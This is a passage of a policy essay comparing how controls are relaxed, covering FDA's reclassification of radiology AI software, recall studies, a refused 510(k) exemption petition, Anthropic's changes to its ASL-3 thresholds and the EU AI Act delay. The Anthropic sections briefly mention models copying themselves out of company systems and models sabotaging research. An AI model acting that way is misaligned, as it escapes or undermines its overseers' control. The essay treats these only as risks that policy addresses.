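| False alarms and missed findings | Show that radiologists perform better with the software, using enough cases from important groups of patients |
| Use on the wrong patients or images | State which patients, scanners and imaging settings the software suits |
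| Use in the wrong way | Describe how radiologists should read images with the software and what training they need |
| Software failure | Test the design, and warn users when the software is likely to perform badly |

Manufacturers still need 510(k) clearance, but the evidence can be lighter. If a new product has the same intended use as its predicate but works differently, FDA may accept a comparison of the two on the same images. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* looked at 11 US products for detecting or diagnosing breast cancer, a somewhat broader group. For six of them, the evidence came from tests of the software without radiologists. At least three of the six were upgrades of products that had already been studied with radiologists, which makes the lighter evidence easier to defend.

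FDA received only two comments on its proposal. One asked it to require data from clinical use, regular retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. FDA refused all three in its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). It explained that in nearly 20 years it had never required studies after sale for this software and had seen no signals that they were needed. This reasoning is close to circular, since an agency that requires no such studies will see few signals. FDA did keep its general power to order surveillance of Class II devices. The reclassification took effect in February 2020, almost five years after FDA announced that it was considering the change.

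### What later studies found

Later evidence on recalls is indirect, because it covers AI-enabled devices of every kind. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

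*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the raw figures. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once the analysis adjusted for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The two papers also used nearly the same FDA list, so neither independently confirms the other. Missing clinical evidence is a warning sign, but neither paper shows that it causes recalls.

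Recalls also provide little evidence about whether a product helps anyone. The best evidence of that comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening supported by newer AI software or to the usual reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the AI-supported method was at least about as good. Such trials are rare, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests.

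### Two attempts to go further

A device type can also stay in Class II but no longer need 510(k) clearance. On 15 January 2021, five days before a change of president, HHS proposed this for 83 Class II types and one unclassified type. The list included home ventilators. The American College of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021) noted that it also included some imaging AI.

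The proposal was based entirely on a count of adverse event reports, and for 50 of the device types HHS had looked only for deaths. One of these had no reported deaths but 52 reported injuries. HHS and FDA withdrew the whole proposal three months later, under new leadership. They pointed out that a low count may mean few people use the device, and they found no evidence that HHS had notified FDA beforehand.

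The second attempt came in October 2025, when Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned FDA to exempt several types of detection, diagnosis and triage software if the manufacturer already had a clearance and followed extra safeguards, including monitoring after sale. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argued that the US could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assisted with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

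FDA refused the exemption in April 2026, and most of the 45 or more comments had also opposed it. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency's best argument came from its own files. Over several years, it had put every application for one type of software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had a clearance for similar software. FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice errors, since checking whether a mark on a mammogram was right often requires a biopsy. It suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead.

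Before a regulator drops a check, it should look at what problems the check still catches, which is better evidence than a count of injuries.

### Anthropic's threshold for self-copying models

AI companies can relax their own rules with much less procedure. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic turned its ASL-3 threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint. The old test was roughly whether a model succeeded at more than half of a range of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Under the new policy, Anthropic would only "aim" to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

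Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it set the original threshold to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it later decided abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. It also added a threshold for AI research. One way for a model to reach it was to speed up progress so much that effective compute grew about 1,000-fold in a year. Anthropic's rough estimate for a normal year was 35-fold, so this would fit about two normal years of growth into one (35² ≈ 1,200).

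*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary with replies from readers, argues that the new threshold was much higher than the old one and that the policy as a whole was vaguer. The old policy also covered containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, while the new one covered only security against theft. Anthropic's leaders would also make the main decisions without a strong outside audit.

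The author later withdrew a separate accusation that Anthropic had misdescribed its old threshold, and came to agree that promising specific safeguards far in advance would waste resources. The author kept the complaint about audits, which is the most persuasive one, because a company that replaces a fixed rule with its own judgement needs somebody else to check that judgement.

Even this critic accepted that no model had crossed the old threshold, so Anthropic wasn't escaping a requirement that already applied. The company explained its change of mind openly but cited no new test or study showing that self-copying models were less dangerous than it had thought.

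### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic had previously promised that ASL-3 security would deal with most of the risk from its own staff, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May it widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, eight days before it first activated ASL-3.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applies it to anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no special skill at theft would qualify. The standard therefore left out employees who could get at the weights by ordinary means, but still covered other employees.

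Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For automated research, the main danger was sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't depend on theft.

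The second reason is sound, but the first is incomplete. One employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. Whether the risk is small depends on how many employees have access and how closely the company watches them, and the policy gives no figure for either.

Critics also objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before having to meet it. One reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had doubted in 2024 that the company would stick to its original ASL-3 security commitments. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic sincerely concluded that the old standard was excessive or was going to miss its own deadline, so a change at such a moment needs stronger evidence than usual.

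### Europe's postponement and its device rules

Legislators also change rules shortly before they take effect. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment that came into force in late July 2026, days before the first deadline, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Many large European companies had also asked for a pause.

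Late standards are a fair reason for a delay, since companies can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out, but they aren't evidence that the systems are less dangerous than lawmakers thought. The delay will also have a lasting effect, because systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt. A recruitment program that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore escape rules that would have applied to it under the original timetable. Lawmakers could have avoided this by keeping the original cut-off date for the exemption.

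In December 2025, the European Commission proposed permanent changes to the medical device rules. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11, with the aim of letting more software into the lower classes, and would stop the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The current Rule 11 applies unless the European Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

The case for some revision is good, since a literal reading of Rule 11 can put a program that counts irregular heartbeats in the same class as one that prescribes drugs by itself. The most useful evidence would be how often notified bodies find serious faults in Class IIa software, which is the kind of evidence FDA used against Harrison.ai's petition. If they rarely find any, their time is better spent elsewhere, but if they often do, moving the software to a lower class would let those faults through.

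### How to tell learning from erosion

A regulator may relax a control because it has learned something or because it has yielded to pressure. Five questions help tell which: whether there was new evidence, whether that evidence was public, who decided, what replaced the old control, and whether the change can be reversed.

| Change | New evidence | Public? | Who decided | Replacement | Reversible? |
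|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software, 2020 | Long review experience, little from real use | Yes | FDA | Special controls and 510(k) clearance | Yes, but slowly |
| 510(k) exemptions, proposed in 2021 | A count of reports | Yes | HHS, apparently without FDA | None | Withdrawn before it took effect |
| Self-copying threshold, 2024 | A changed judgement | The reasons only | Anthropic | A checkpoint and a new threshold | Yes, if Anthropic chooses |
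| ASL-3 insiders, 2025 | An argument about threats | The reasons only | Anthropic | Controls on staff without access to weights | The policy is, a leak isn't |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Late standards | Yes | Parliament and Council | Existing laws | Ends on fixed dates, but exempts more systems |

The change for detection software does best, mainly because FDA assigned a new control to each risk that the old one had covered. It would have done better if FDA had accepted the request for data from clinical use. Of the changes that took effect, the one on insiders does worst. The company that benefited made the decision, published an argument without figures, and did not replace the protection it removed. The company's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause, was a larger relaxation, but it added duties to publish risk reports.

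"New evidence" should mean evidence that could have counted against the change. Ten years without an injury report are reassuring only if someone would have noticed any injuries. The regulator should also state in advance what would restore the old tier, such as a certain number of serious faults in the first two years, so that it doesn't have to argue the whole case again.

If a company wants to relax a requirement within, say, six months of having to meet it, an outside body should have to approve the change, and the change should expire after a year unless new evidence supports it. A company with a good reason would lose little under this rule. Where possible, the regulator should also relax the requirement for a few systems first, keep it in place for the rest, and compare the results before relaxing it for more.
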